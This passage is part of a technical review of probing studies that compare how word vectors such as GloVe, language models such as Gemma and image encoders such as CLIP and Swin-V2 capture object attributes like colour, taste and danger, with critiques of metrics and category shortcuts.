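Abdou and colleagues distinguish two explanations for such gaps: either the information is missing or the training method fails to extract it. Gemma's score makes the second explanation more likely for much of what GloVe misses, but doesn't prove it, because Gemma's training text is private and, at 3 trillion tokens, several times larger than GloVe's.

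Oneata and colleagues list DeBERTa as trained on far less text than GloVe, yet it scores 6.4 points higher. This contradicts their claim that language models trained on more data do consistently better. Carlson and colleagues also found that more text did not reliably improve GloVe. The method of learning probably matters more than the quantity of text, at least at this scale.

Gemma was also given ten sentences per word. Leaving a concept's known attributes out of these sentences made little difference, but a sentence about squeezing a lemon into tea still hints at the lemon's attributes. Running the bare word through all of Gemma's layers would show how much the sentences contribute, but the published runs with bare words stop at the input layer.

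### The choice of layer can reverse the ranking

Gemma's input layer stores one fixed vector for each piece of a word, so it is a static embedding much like GloVe. It scores 32.8 on this test with a space before the word, which is still worse than GloVe. Without the space, the probes find only a quarter of the concepts that have a given attribute.

The knowledge that makes Gemma competitive becomes readable further up. These runs all use ten sentences per word and average over all the pieces of the word:

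| Model | Layers | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 0 to 6, averaged | 40.1 |
| Gemma | 0 to 9, averaged | 41.8 |
| Gemma | 9 to 18, averaged | 46.6 |
| Gemma | 18 (last) | 44.9 |
| DeBERTa | 0 to 4, averaged | 43.9 |
| DeBERTa | 0 to 6, averaged | 45.5 |
| DeBERTa | 12 (last) | 31.4 |
| BERT | 0 to 4, averaged | 32.0 |
| BERT | 0 to 6, averaged | 33.8 |
| GPT-2 | 12 (last) | 31.0 |

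Gemma overtakes GloVe once the average includes its lower layers up to the sixth, but it needs the upper half of the network to overtake Numberbatch. (Using only the last piece of each word then takes it from 46.6 to the 49.8 in the main results.)

DeBERTa shows the opposite pattern. Its last layer scores 14 points below the average for the lower half of its layers, so anyone who used only the last layer would conclude that GloVe captures more knowledge about objects. A likely reason is that DeBERTa is trained to detect which words in a sentence have been replaced, and its last layer may keep the information needed for that task and drop much of the rest.

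BERT and GPT-2, two older contextual models, score below GloVe in every setting that Oneata and colleagues report. They tested GPT-2 only with its last layer, but Gemma's best setting beat its last-layer score by just 4.9 points, and the same gain would put GPT-2 at about 36, still below GloVe. Making a word's vector depend on the sentence is evidently not enough to beat GloVe's fixed vectors.

Oneata and colleagues kept trying new settings for Gemma partly because its early scores were lower than they expected. They had no such reason to keep working on GloVe, so the 10.7-point gap between the two compares standard downloaded GloVe vectors with embeddings extracted from Gemma using carefully tuned settings.

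### CLIP's text side scores below Numberbatch

CLIP's text encoder takes words as input, as the word vectors do, but it was trained on them alongside images. It scores 43.0, which is 3.9 points above GloVe and 1.1 below Numberbatch. On the easier Binder task, it has the lowest score of any language model in the study.

So learning to match captions with pictures did not give CLIP's text encoder an advantage over word vectors combined with a knowledge graph. The images may still have helped, because CLIP trained on much less text than GloVe. Its 400 million captions would total 8 billion words if they averaged 20 words each, about a hundredth of GloVe's training text. CLIP's more powerful network could also have made up for the smaller amount of text, and we can't tell from the scores which one did.

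CLIP's image encoder scores 5.4 points higher than its text encoder, even though training brings the vectors of a photograph and its caption closer together. One plausible reason is that photographs directly show properties such as a lemon's colour and shape. If that explains much of the difference, it also explains some of image encoders' lead over GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch.

Connecting an image encoder to a language model doesn't seem to add anything the probes can detect. PaliGemma's encoder started out as SigLIP and scores about the same after further training. LLaVA-1.5 builds on a CLIP encoder and scores 3.4 points lower than CLIP.

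### Did Swin-V2 learn without labels?

Oneata and colleagues lead their project page with the finding that self-supervised vision models are surprisingly good at predicting attributes. These models learn from tasks generated automatically from the images, so nobody has to label the images. The best evidence is that Swin-V2, the top vision-only encoder, beats Numberbatch by 2.9 points.

According to Oneata and colleagues, Swin-V2 was trained with SimMIM, a method that Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SimMIM* (2021). SimMIM hides random squares of a picture, covering 60% of it by default, and trains the network to predict the red, green and blue values of the missing pixels. The training loss is the average absolute error. This training doesn't require labels for the objects in a picture, such as "lemon".

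But the appendix of *Seeing What Tastes Good* gives the exact file, "swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k", and the model in it was almost certainly trained with labels. In *Swin Transformer V2*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used SimMIM for their two biggest models, huge and giant, and wrote that "other sizes are trained by an image classification task". The file contains the large size, which they trained for 90 passes through ImageNet-22K (also known as ImageNet-21K), a collection of 14 million photographs in about 22,000 classes. They used 192×192-pixel pictures and a window of 12, which match the numbers in the file name.

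The download page also supports this. Hugging Face tags *swinv2_large_window12_192.ms_in22k* as "Image Classification", and its file is 917 megabytes. A related Hugging Face model, *swinv2_large_window12to16_192to256.ms_in22k_ft_in1k*, sorts pictures into only 1,000 classes, and its file is 792 megabytes. The difference of 125 megabytes is about what the extra classes would need, since each class requires 1,536 weights of four bytes and 21,000 more classes add 129 megabytes.

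The mix-up is understandable because Microsoft, which developed Swin-V2, lists SimMIM as one of the whole family's improvements in its catalogue entry for a smaller model.

Without Swin-V2, the case for learning from images alone rests on DINOv2, since ViT-MAE scores below GloVe. DINOv2 beats GloVe by 5.4 points on McRae×THINGS, which is still impressive for a model trained without captions or labels. But it only ties with Numberbatch. It is 0.4 points ahead on McRae×THINGS and has a slightly lower error on the Binder ratings, but is 1.2 points behind on the easier Binder task.

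The correction also undermines Oneata and colleagues' conclusion that class labels seem to make image encoders worse at capturing attributes. They base this on Swin-V2's lead over Max ViT. If both models were trained with labels on the same 14 million photographs, the 3.7-point gap must come from something else, such as network design.

Earlier work fits the corrected picture better. As Oneata and colleagues recount, Merullo and colleagues (2023) connected frozen image encoders to frozen language models and had the combined models write captions. CLIP did best, an encoder trained on class labels came second, and one trained on images alone came last. Li and colleagues (2024) similarly found that image vectors line up better with language-model vectors if the image encoder learned from labels.

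Swin-V2's score is still informative because class labels contain very little information. They indicate which photographs show lemons, but they don't indicate that lemons are sour or grow on trees. Word vectors get the same information without labels, since every mention of a lemon uses the same word. Microsoft has also released versions of the large Swin-V2 that were trained with SimMIM, so someone could run the intended test.

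### Do the models succeed on the same attributes?

Equal averages can hide different strengths, so Oneata and colleagues also compared the models attribute by attribute. For each pair of models, they computed the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if there is no such relation. Here are four of the attributes for Swin-V2 and Gemma:

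| Attribute | Swin-V2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | 78.5 | 75.7 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 51.0 |

The correlation over these four attributes is 0.98, even though Gemma scores 12 points higher on "is dangerous", because both models score much higher on the first two attributes than on the last two.

Over the full lists, scores correlate strongly between all pairs of reasonably good models, and most strongly between two image encoders or two language models. CLIP's text encoder is a partial exception because its scores are relatively close to those of image encoders in general, including ones it never trained with. Swin-V2 is relatively close to the language models on the Binder ratings, possibly because of its class labels.

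Word vectors and image encoders broadly score well and badly on the same attributes, but this is weaker evidence of shared knowledge than it seems. Some attributes are hard for every model regardless of what it learned, because few concepts have them or because GPT-4o's answers are unreliable. For example, all the models do worst on "different sizes", and it is hard to say which objects should count. These shared difficulties raise the correlation between any two models.

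The scores also don't show which concepts a probe gets right. Oneata and colleagues call their analysis a correlation between "model predictions", but they correlate scores. Two probes for "is dangerous" would have identical scores if each found half of the dangerous things and raised equally many false alarms, even if one found the weapons and the other the predators. Comparing the probes' individual answers would show whether they get the same concepts right.

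Oneata and colleagues see the high correlations as a sign that vision and language models converge, in line with earlier studies that compared nearest neighbours. But a probe needs only one useful direction per attribute, so similar scores don't show that a concept has the same neighbours in both models.

### Encoders released since

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of McRae×THINGS with newer image encoders such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. Chen and colleagues cite the study but looked only at colour. The tie between DINOv2 and Numberbatch is the result most likely to change, since DINOv2 has a successor and Numberbatch's recommended version is from 2019.

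*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) does include the newer encoders, with four versions of DINOv3 among its 14 models, but it uses a different test. The models are given pictures of written words, and the test checks whether words with related meanings get related vectors, after controlling for spelling and appearance. The main finding is that vision transformers learn word meaning from images alone.

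That finding makes it harder to call an encoder vision-only. Photographs contain shop signs, packaging and book covers, so even a model trained without captions may have been trained on images of the word "lemon" printed next to a picture of one. Nobody seems to have measured how much of DINOv2's 44.5 points comes from text in its training images.

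## Which kinds of attribute text captures and which it misses

GloVe's score of 39.1 on McRae×THINGS is an average over 278 attributes, some much easier for it than others. It is fairly easy to work out from word vectors that a lemon is a fruit, and much harder to work out that it is yellow. Researchers found this about ten years ago. Newer results support only part of what it suggested, which was that text is good for learning an object's class and uses, and images for learning its appearance.

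### A fruit is easier to detect than a yellow thing

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, picked 20 attributes from the McRae norms, each of which applied to at least 25 of the 541 concepts. Seven were taxonomic, such as "is a fruit", and 13 were not, such as "is yellow". They trained a linear classifier for each attribute on four sets of word vectors, including the GloVe vectors that Oneata and colleagues later tested. These are GloVe's F1 scores for all seven classes and for seven of the other attributes:

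| Class | F1 | Other attribute | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | 0.86 | is dangerous | 0.47 |
| is clothing | 0.84 | is large | 0.41 |
| is a vegetable | 0.81 | is green | 0.40 |
| is a fruit | 0.80 | is fast | 0.34 |
| is an animal | 0.77 | is loud | 0.27 |
| is a mammal | 0.69 | is black | 0.20 |
| is a weapon | 0.64 | is yellow | 0.14 |

GloVe averaged 0.77 on the classes and 0.31 on the other attributes, and the other three sets of vectors showed the same pattern. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, because the other attributes applied to more concepts than the classes did (61 on average, against 42). Guessing therefore scores higher on the other attributes, and subtracting the score expected from guessing would widen the gap from 46 points to about 50.

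Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that classes are easy to capture from text because each is a bundle of attributes that occur together. Fruits tend to be sweet and juicy and to grow on trees, whereas lemons, canaries and school buses have little in common except their colour. The norms support this explanation. The average correlation between an attribute and the five others that most often went with it was 0.62 for classes and 0.32 for the rest.

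Text can be strong evidence that something is a fruit even if it is weak evidence for each attribute of fruit, because a probe can combine the attributes. Suppose every attribute shifts a word's vector by 1 along its own direction, and random variation along each direction has a standard deviation of 2. A probe for one attribute then has a signal half as large as the noise. If the members of a class share nine such attributes, a probe for the class can add up all nine directions. The signal is then 9, but the noise is only 2 × √9 = 6 because independent errors partly cancel, so the signal is 1.5 times the noise.

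Two choices in the study probably widened the gap between taxonomic and other attributes. Rubinstein and colleagues left out non-taxonomic attributes that nearly coincide with a class, such as "has feathers", which would have been easy to predict. They also treated an attribute as absent if fewer than five people had listed it, and the missing labels probably lowered scores for sizes and colours more than for classes.

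### Whiskers, triangles and weddings

Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested many more attributes. They formed their hypothesis on the McRae norms and then checked it on 597 concepts and 775 features from the CSLB norms. They compared perceptual features with classes and uses and, unlike Oneata and colleagues, regularised their probes.

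With GloVe vectors from 840 billion tokens of web pages, the median F1 was 8 to 24 points higher for classes and uses than for perceptual features (95% confidence interval), and with word2vec it was 7 to 21 points higher. With GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and newswire, the interval ran from −1 to 16, so there may be no difference. With those vectors, uses scored far below perceptual features on average.

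That exception matters because the method was the same and only the text differed. One possible reason is that the web has many recipes, shop pages and instructions, which contain more about what people do with ordinary objects than encyclopedias and news reports do. If so, what text captures depends partly on which text is used.

The examples that Lucy and Gauthier give also show how much each type varies:

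| Type | F1 below 50% | F1 above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | is triangular, is curved | has whiskers, has a shell |
| Other senses | is chewy, is high-pitched | is juicy, is hard |
| Functional | is for weddings, is carried | does chop, is edible |
| Taxonomic | is a home, is an ingredient | is a boat, is seafood |
| Encyclopedic | is collectable, is powerful | does not fly, is kept in a cage |

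How well text captures an attribute seems to depend less on the attribute's type than on whether the things that have it are alike in other ways. Whiskers and triangular shapes are equally visible, but whiskers belong mostly to mammals, while almost anything can be triangular. Likewise, boats resemble one another more than ingredients do.

Encyclopedic features had the lowest median in all three sets of vectors. This is weak evidence about encyclopedic knowledge, because the category is a catch-all that includes features such as "is fresh" and "is scary".

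### Why writers mention green bananas

Some attributes are rare in text because they are typical. Writers don't need to say that an ordinary lemon is yellow, since readers will assume it. This habit of leaving out the obvious is called reporting bias.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured this for colour. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. Then they counted how often a colour word comes just before the object's name in Google Books and Wikipedia:

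| Objects | Examples | Google Books | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | carrot, spinach | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Two to four typical colours | apple, street light | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Any colour | shirt, car | 20.3% | 3.0% |

Writers state an object's colour less often when it is more predictable. The colours they do state can also mislead. In Google Books, "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is noteworthy.

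GloVe's equation shows what such a ratio does to a vector. Subtracting the equation for "banana" and "yellow" from the one for "banana" and "green" leaves

v_banana · (ṽ_green − ṽ_yellow) = log(X_green / X_yellow) − (b̃_green − b̃_yellow)

Here X_green and X_yellow are the counts of the two colours near "banana". If their ratio is 4.3, its logarithm is 1.46. Some of this only reflects that "green" is a more common word. If "green" were twice as common overall, the biases would absorb about 0.69, and the remaining 0.77 would pull the vector for "banana" towards "green". (The real ratio may differ, since GloVe counts words up to ten places away.)

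The counts still give some information about objects' colours. For objects with one typical colour, the colour that most often precedes the name was the right one 43.9% of the time. The correlation between the counts and people's ratings was similar for all three groups of objects, between 0.42 and 0.47. The study is therefore better evidence that writers omit predictable colours than that the colours they mention are especially wrong.

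GloVe does worse than simple counting on this kind of question. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Obvious*, asked several models for the typical colour of 109 objects:

| Method | Correct colour |
|---|---|
| Random order | 11.9% |
| GloVe, colour word with the highest cosine | 28.4% |
| Counts of word pairs in Google's text data | 44.0% |
| GPT-3, a text-trained language model | 74.3% |
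| CLIP, given photographs of the object | 84.4% |

GloVe does poorly here partly because the cosine measures whether two words have similar neighbours rather than whether they occur together. "Banana" and "yellow" can often appear side by side and still have quite different neighbours. A trained probe avoids this problem, but GloVe's F1 with the probe is still only 0.14 on "is yellow", which suggests that the cosine isn't the only cause.

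Yang and colleagues also used the models to rank 209 adjectives, including non-visual ones such as "expensive", for the objects in the McRae norms. GPT-3's top-ranked adjective was correct for 37.9% of objects, compared with 28.5% for CLIP and 16.3% for GloVe. CLIP's lead over GPT-3 was therefore limited to colour, which is visible in CLIP's training photographs.

### Text contains more about colour than GloVe extracts

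GPT-3's 74.3% suggests that text does convey the colours of things. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence, using the 521 objects of Paik and colleagues. Earlier language models had done no better than word counts. RoBERTa, for example, gave green as the usual colour of bananas. But the largest GPT-3, with five worked examples in its prompt, was right about 82.3% of the objects with one typical colour. Google's PaLM reached 80.8%, and the smallest GPT-3 only 19.7%.

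Liu and colleagues caution that they counted only colour words next to the object's name. A large model may learn the colour from a longer passage that states it, and may also have learned from words like "most" which statements describe typical cases. Both kinds of information come from text, so reporting bias makes colours harder to learn but not impossible. GloVe is poorly suited to correcting this bias because it counts nearby words regardless of what the sentence says.

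Reporting bias also affects multimodal models, because people write the captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) uses linguistics and psychology to predict what kinds of information captions will omit, and confirms that they are scarce in public image-text datasets. Models trained on such datasets did poorly on the kinds of reasoning that need this information. Giving caption writers different instructions restored some of it.

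For colour, however, photographs contain information that captions leave out. Paik and colleagues trained small networks to predict an object's colours from a model's vectors. Predictions from CLIP's text encoder, which was given only words, had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2. CLIP's text encoder scores below Numberbatch over all attributes, so training with images may help with some attributes much more than with others.

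### Text for uses, images for looks

In 2016, the evidence still favoured a neat division between what text and images capture. Collell and Moens (2016), in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?*, compared GloVe with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on 43 attributes and 400 concepts from the McRae norms. They averaged AlexNet's vectors for up to 500 photographs of each concept. ResNet, a newer image classifier, gave similar results.

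AlexNet generally did better on colour, motion, and form and surface, while GloVe did better on functional and encyclopedic attributes. Neither was clearly better on classes, where AlexNet was better at recognising birds and GloVe at recognising weapons.

Collell and Moens explain the exceptions by how much the objects look alike. Birds resemble one another, but the weapons in the norms look different, since they include a rock, a bow and a rifle. GloVe did better than AlexNet on "has a handle", which is classed as a visual attribute, perhaps because a doorknob and the handle of a bag share a purpose but not a shape. AlexNet did better on "lays eggs", which is classed as encyclopedic but applies to animals that often look alike.

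The evidence that GloVe captures encyclopedic and functional attributes better than AlexNet was always weak. Only four of the 43 attributes were encyclopedic and three functional, and AlexNet did better on one of the encyclopedic ones.

### The division in 2025

Oneata and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer image encoders and many more attributes. Of their ten attribute types, taxonomic, motion and taste were the easiest to predict, and "is a mammal" was the easiest single attribute for every model.

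Oneata and colleagues replicate the finding that word vectors are best at classes using a complete set of labels, so gaps in the norms can't fully explain it. Image encoders are also good at classes, as Collell and Moens had already noticed with AlexNet, so the pattern isn't specific to text.

A general split between perceptual and non-perceptual attributes is less well supported. Taste and motion are perceptual, yet they are also among the easiest types for word vectors. Rubinstein and colleagues could not have seen this, because their 13 non-taxonomic attributes included no tastes and only one about movement, "is fast". The ease of taste and motion also fits the contrast between whiskers and triangles, since sweet things are nearly all food and things that swim or fly are mostly animals.

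Image encoders, especially multimodal ones, now generally beat all three sets of word vectors even on uses and encyclopedic facts, where GloVe used to have the advantage. Collell and Moens used the same 840-billion-token GloVe vectors, so GloVe has not become worse. The image encoders have improved, but the concepts, attributes and answer key have also changed, and nobody seems to have run AlexNet on the new test to see how much each change contributed.

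The image encoders did better even though the answer key probably favours models that learned from text. One reason may be that things with the same use often look alike or appear in the same places. For example, most cutting tools have a visible blade, and many kitchen tools appear on worktops. Captions and class labels could also have helped the encoders.

It would be wrong to conclude that images are now better than text for such attributes, because Gemma remains competitive. These are F1 selectivity scores for four attributes:

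| Attribute | Type | CLIP, image side | CLIP, text side | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has 4 legs | visual | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| made of wood | visual | 47.8 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| tastes sweet | taste | 72.9 | 59.8 | 71.8 |
| is dangerous | encyclopedic | 44.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |

Gemma leads on danger, which is hard to see in a photograph of a bottle of poison, for example. Rubinstein and colleagues, and later Sommerauer and Fokkens, found that static vectors also do better on danger than on colour. CLIP's image side leads its text side by the widest margin on sweetness, which no photograph shows directly. Four attributes are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that images help only with appearance.

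### Knowing that colour matters without knowing the colour

The Binder ratings cover experiences that people rarely put into feature lists. For example, coffee rates high on taste and smell, and dog rates high on sound and on the movement of living things (*Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, 2026). In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) predicted these ratings from word vectors for all 535 words in the set, including verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns.

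He trained GloVe and two other kinds of word vector on two collections of text. To predict each word's ratings, he fitted a mapping from vectors to ratings on the other 534 words. The best combination, skip-gram with a small neural network, reached an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the real ratings. GloVe reached 0.55 on the same text.

The vectors predicted social, cognitive and causal attributes best, with correlations generally above 0.7 for the best combination. Sensory, motor, spatial and temporal attributes were harder to predict, which fits the view that language is a better source of abstract than perceptual knowledge. Emotions were also harder to predict than social attributes. But the vectors predicted some sensory attributes (vision, pattern, shape, texture and sound) about as well as the abstract ones.

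These exceptions are less impressive than they look. Utsumi points out that a rating records how much an attribute matters to a concept, but often not the attribute's value. A lemon and a blueberry could have the same rating for colour, so vectors could predict it correctly without any information about which of them is yellow. The task is also easier because the words include both objects and abstractions. Nearly every object has a shape and "advantage" has none, so vectors that only separate objects from abstractions would get many of the shape ratings roughly right.

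A high Binder rating for "bright" means that the thing is bright, whereas a high rating for colour or shape means only that the property matters to the concept. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) reviews several studies of these ratings. Two of them found that word vectors predict colour and shape well but "bright" and "dark" less well, and one of the two found the same weakness for "slow". So the vectors predict whether a property matters better than they predict what the property is. We would expect this if they contain "colour is important for lemons" more reliably than "lemons are yellow".

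Carter and colleagues also tested whether naming the attribute would improve predictions. Using word2vec and the contextual model BERT, they compared vectors for a bare word, such as "charcoal", with vectors for a phrase, such as "the brightness of charcoal". Predictions were very good for shape and modest for brightness, and the phrases did not improve them. So the difficulty with brightness probably isn't just that a static vector has to represent every aspect of a word's meaning at once.

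### Why a low error on taste can mislead

The largest recent test uses *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), for which 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience 39,707 words through six senses and with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sensing of things inside the body, such as hunger.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the 34,110 words and phrases that also had GloVe and word2vec vectors. They trained on 70% of the words, used 15% to tune the method and tested on the remaining 15%. Their measure was the mean squared error over all 11 ratings:

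| Vectors | Constant guess | Average of five nearest words | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| word2vec | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| BERT | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

GloVe's best error of 0.017 is 39% lower than that of the constant guess, which predicts the average training rating for every word. On the original scale of 0 to 5, the typical error is about 0.65 points instead of 0.84. The vectors clearly contain information about the senses, but they leave most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

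Prediction errors were lowest for taste and smell and highest for vision and hearing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence captures taste and smell well. However, low errors are also easier to achieve for those senses because their ratings tend to be low. Most words have nothing to do with taste, so a program that predicts almost no taste for every word is nearly always close. *Dutch sensory modality norms* reports that the English ratings are highest on average for vision and lowest for smell and taste. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* found a similar pattern when people rated ambiguous words in sentences, such as "bat" in a sentence about a furry bat.

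Raw error can make a program that learned nothing about taste look better than one that learned a good deal about vision. Suppose 98 of 100 words have a taste rating of 0 and the other two have a rating of 0.8. A program that guesses the average, 0.016, for every word has a mean squared error of 0.013. If half the words have a vision rating of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, guessing the average of 0.7 gives an error of 0.04. A program that learns enough about vision to halve that error still has an error of 0.02.

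A fairer measure would divide the error for each sense by the error of a constant guess for that sense. The predictions beat the constant guess for every sense, so the vectors contain some information about taste and smell. But the low errors are not evidence that the vectors contain more information about those senses than about vision.

Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues also hints that the order of the errors is unreliable. They used BERT to predict which senses made-up words would suggest, and asked 281 students to choose the words that best fitted each sense. The predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for vision and 0.54 for taste, with no significant correlation for smell. Hearing had one of the highest errors on real words but the best result on made-up words among the five traditional senses. This is only a hint because made-up words test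 associations with spelling more than knowledge of objects.

### Is sound really the hardest?

Oneata and colleagues also report raw errors for the Binder ratings. "Sound" was the hardest attribute to predict for most of their models and "angry" the easiest. Sadness and disgust were relatively easy too, although Utsumi had found emotions harder than social attributes.

The spread of the ratings could explain much of this. All 155 concepts are objects, and few objects have anything to do with anger, so predicting an anger rating near the minimum would be about right for most of them. Sound ratings probably range much more widely, from low for a lemon to high for a trumpet. Utsumi used rank correlations, which don't depend on the spread in this way, and found sound among the better-predicted perceptual attributes. His set also contained many words that don't name objects, so the two results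 may not conflict.

Other evidence does suggest that sound is difficult. Collell and Moens found that neither GloVe nor AlexNet predicted it well, though they had only one attribute for it. None of the four sets of word vectors that Rubinstein and colleagues tested scored above 0.36 on "is loud". Photographs don't record sound, and writers probably have as little reason to mention that a trumpet is loud as that a lemon is yellow. Dividing the error for each Binder attribute by the standard deviation of its ratings would correct for the wider spread of the sound ratings and show whether sound is still the hardest attribute to predict.

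## Whether a probe finds the attribute or only the category

Attributes of taste and motion are easy to predict, perhaps because most of them apply to only one category of thing. A probe for such an attribute may have learned to recognise only the category.

Oneata and colleagues point out that everything that "tastes sweet" in McRae×THINGS is food, so a probe could score well on this attribute just by recognising food. Suppose that 300 of the 1,854 concepts are foods and that 150 of those foods taste sweet (both numbers are made up). A probe that answers "yes" for every food has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 66.7%. Guessing at the base rate would give an F1 of 8.1%. The probe's F1 selectivity is therefore 58.6 points, far above GloVe's average of 39.1, even though it can't tell sweet foods from other foods.

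Some mistakes seem to come from probes detecting the category instead of the attribute. Oneata and colleagues show a few predictions for Swin-V2, Gemma and CLIP's image and text encoders. All four probes for "has 4 legs" classified the kangaroo as having four legs, which is wrong according to the answer key but is what we would expect from a probe that recognises mammals. The image encoders' mistake about tablecloths comes from tablecloths appearing in photographs with tables, not from a shared category.

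Inferring an attribute from a category can be reasonable. Someone who has never eaten a cherimoya might guess that it is sweet because it is a fruit. But such inferences make it hard to tell whether two models contain the same knowledge. If two models only distinguished foods, animals and tools, probes would succeed on the same attributes in both, and their scores would correlate strongly, even if neither model contained any information about taste. This could partly explain the high correlations between word vectors and image encoders.

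### Are one-category attributes easier?

Oneata and colleagues made a first check using the supercategories that come with THINGS. For each attribute, they found the share of its concepts that fall in a single supercategory. If eight of the ten things with some attribute are animals, the share is 0.8. They then correlated these shares with each model's F1 selectivity over all the attributes:

| Model | Correlation |
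|---|---|
| CLIP, image side | 0.594 |
| FastText | 0.578 |
| Numberbatch | 0.573 |
| GloVe | 0.564 |
| SigLIP, image side | 0.561 |
| DINOv2 | 0.552 |
| Gemma | 0.543 |
| ViT-MAE | 0.495 |
| SigLIP, untrained | 0.339 |

Attributes confined to one category are easier for every model, to a similar degree. With 278 attributes, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so there is no real difference between GloVe and SigLIP. The difference between CLIP and Gemma might be real, because some of the error cancels when two models are tested on the same attributes. Even then it would be small, since the shares would account for 35% of the variation in CLIP's scores and 29% in Gemma's.

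So this check gives no reason to think that word vectors rely on categories more than image encoders do. It doesn't show how much either relies on them, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If GloVe scored 20 points higher on every attribute, its correlation would still be 0.564. A low correlation isn't a good sign either, since the untrained network has the lowest, probably because it does badly on nearly everything.

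The shares also measure only recall, although Oneata and colleagues describe them as the extent to which predicting the supercategory would give high precision. If everything that eats grass is an animal, the share is 1, yet answering "yes" for every animal would produce many false positives. A better baseline would be the F1 of the best guess based on one category, as in the sweetness example. Subtracting it from the probe's F1 would show how much the probe adds.

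### Keeping whole categories out of training

If a probe has only learned to recognise mammals, it should fail on chairs. Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Splits Are Equal*, used this idea to test four image encoders on McRae×THINGS. They put each of 53 supercategories entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. In a milder version, they grouped the concepts into 100 clusters with similar Swin-V2 vectors and kept each cluster together. These are the F1 selectivity scores:

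| Image encoder | Random split | Clusters kept together | Supercategories kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |

With supercategories kept together, CLIP's score falls by 24% and Swin-V2's by 42%. The average correlation with the supercategory shares falls from 0.37 to 0.06. More than half of each score remains, so these encoders contain information about attributes that carries over from one category to another.

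The size of the drop is only a rough guide to how much the probes relied on shortcuts. Some of the drop may have another cause. A chair's legs don't look much like a dog's, so a probe trained only on animals has had no chance to learn what the two have in common. On the other hand, the drop doesn't cover the attributes that give probes the most opportunity to use shortcuts, because Fircă and colleagues had to exclude attributes that they couldn't divide between training and test categories. If all sweet things are food, for example, no split by supercategory can test "tastes sweet". These exclusions left 211 attributes.

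At least one of the newer image encoders, DINOv3, has published scores on McRae×THINGS, but they don't suggest much progress over DINOv2. The other three encoders in the table score 4 to 5 points lower on the random split than in the original study, because the attributes and training settings differ. If DINOv2's score of 44.5 fell by as much, it would be about level with DINOv3's.

Fircă and colleagues did not test any word vectors. Doing so would be easy, because their splits are public and GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch need only a lookup for each concept.

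### Firearms, tigers and kitchen knives

*Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) is an earlier study of the same problem in word vectors. Sommerauer and Fokkens looked for attributes shared by things in different categories. Dangerous things, for example, include weapons, animals, drugs and diseases, which have little else in common.

Sommerauer and Fokkens took attributes from the CSLB norms and checked the negative examples, so that a word didn't count as lacking an attribute just because the norms didn't list it. They could infer some negatives from a word's category, since foods, for instance, don't have wheels. But a classifier can reject foods just by distinguishing them from vehicles. They therefore also collected words close to the positive examples, such as words similar to "sledge" and "ship" for "has wheels", asked crowd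 workers whether the attribute applied, and kept only the clear cases.

They then compared two ways of finding an attribute in the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, which are also one of the inputs to Numberbatch. The first method trained a classifier, either linear or a small neural network. The second averaged the vectors of all the known positive examples and labelled the words with the highest cosine similarity to that average as positive. If both methods work, the attribute may simply follow overall similarity, but if only the classifier works, the vectors seem to contain something more specific.

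Here are their F1 scores for six attributes, next to the score for answering "yes" to everything, which follows from the number of examples:

| Attribute | Always "yes" | Similarity to the average | Linear classifier | Neural network (better of two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is dangerous | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| is yellow | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| is red | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
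| is black | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| made of wood | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| has wheels | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

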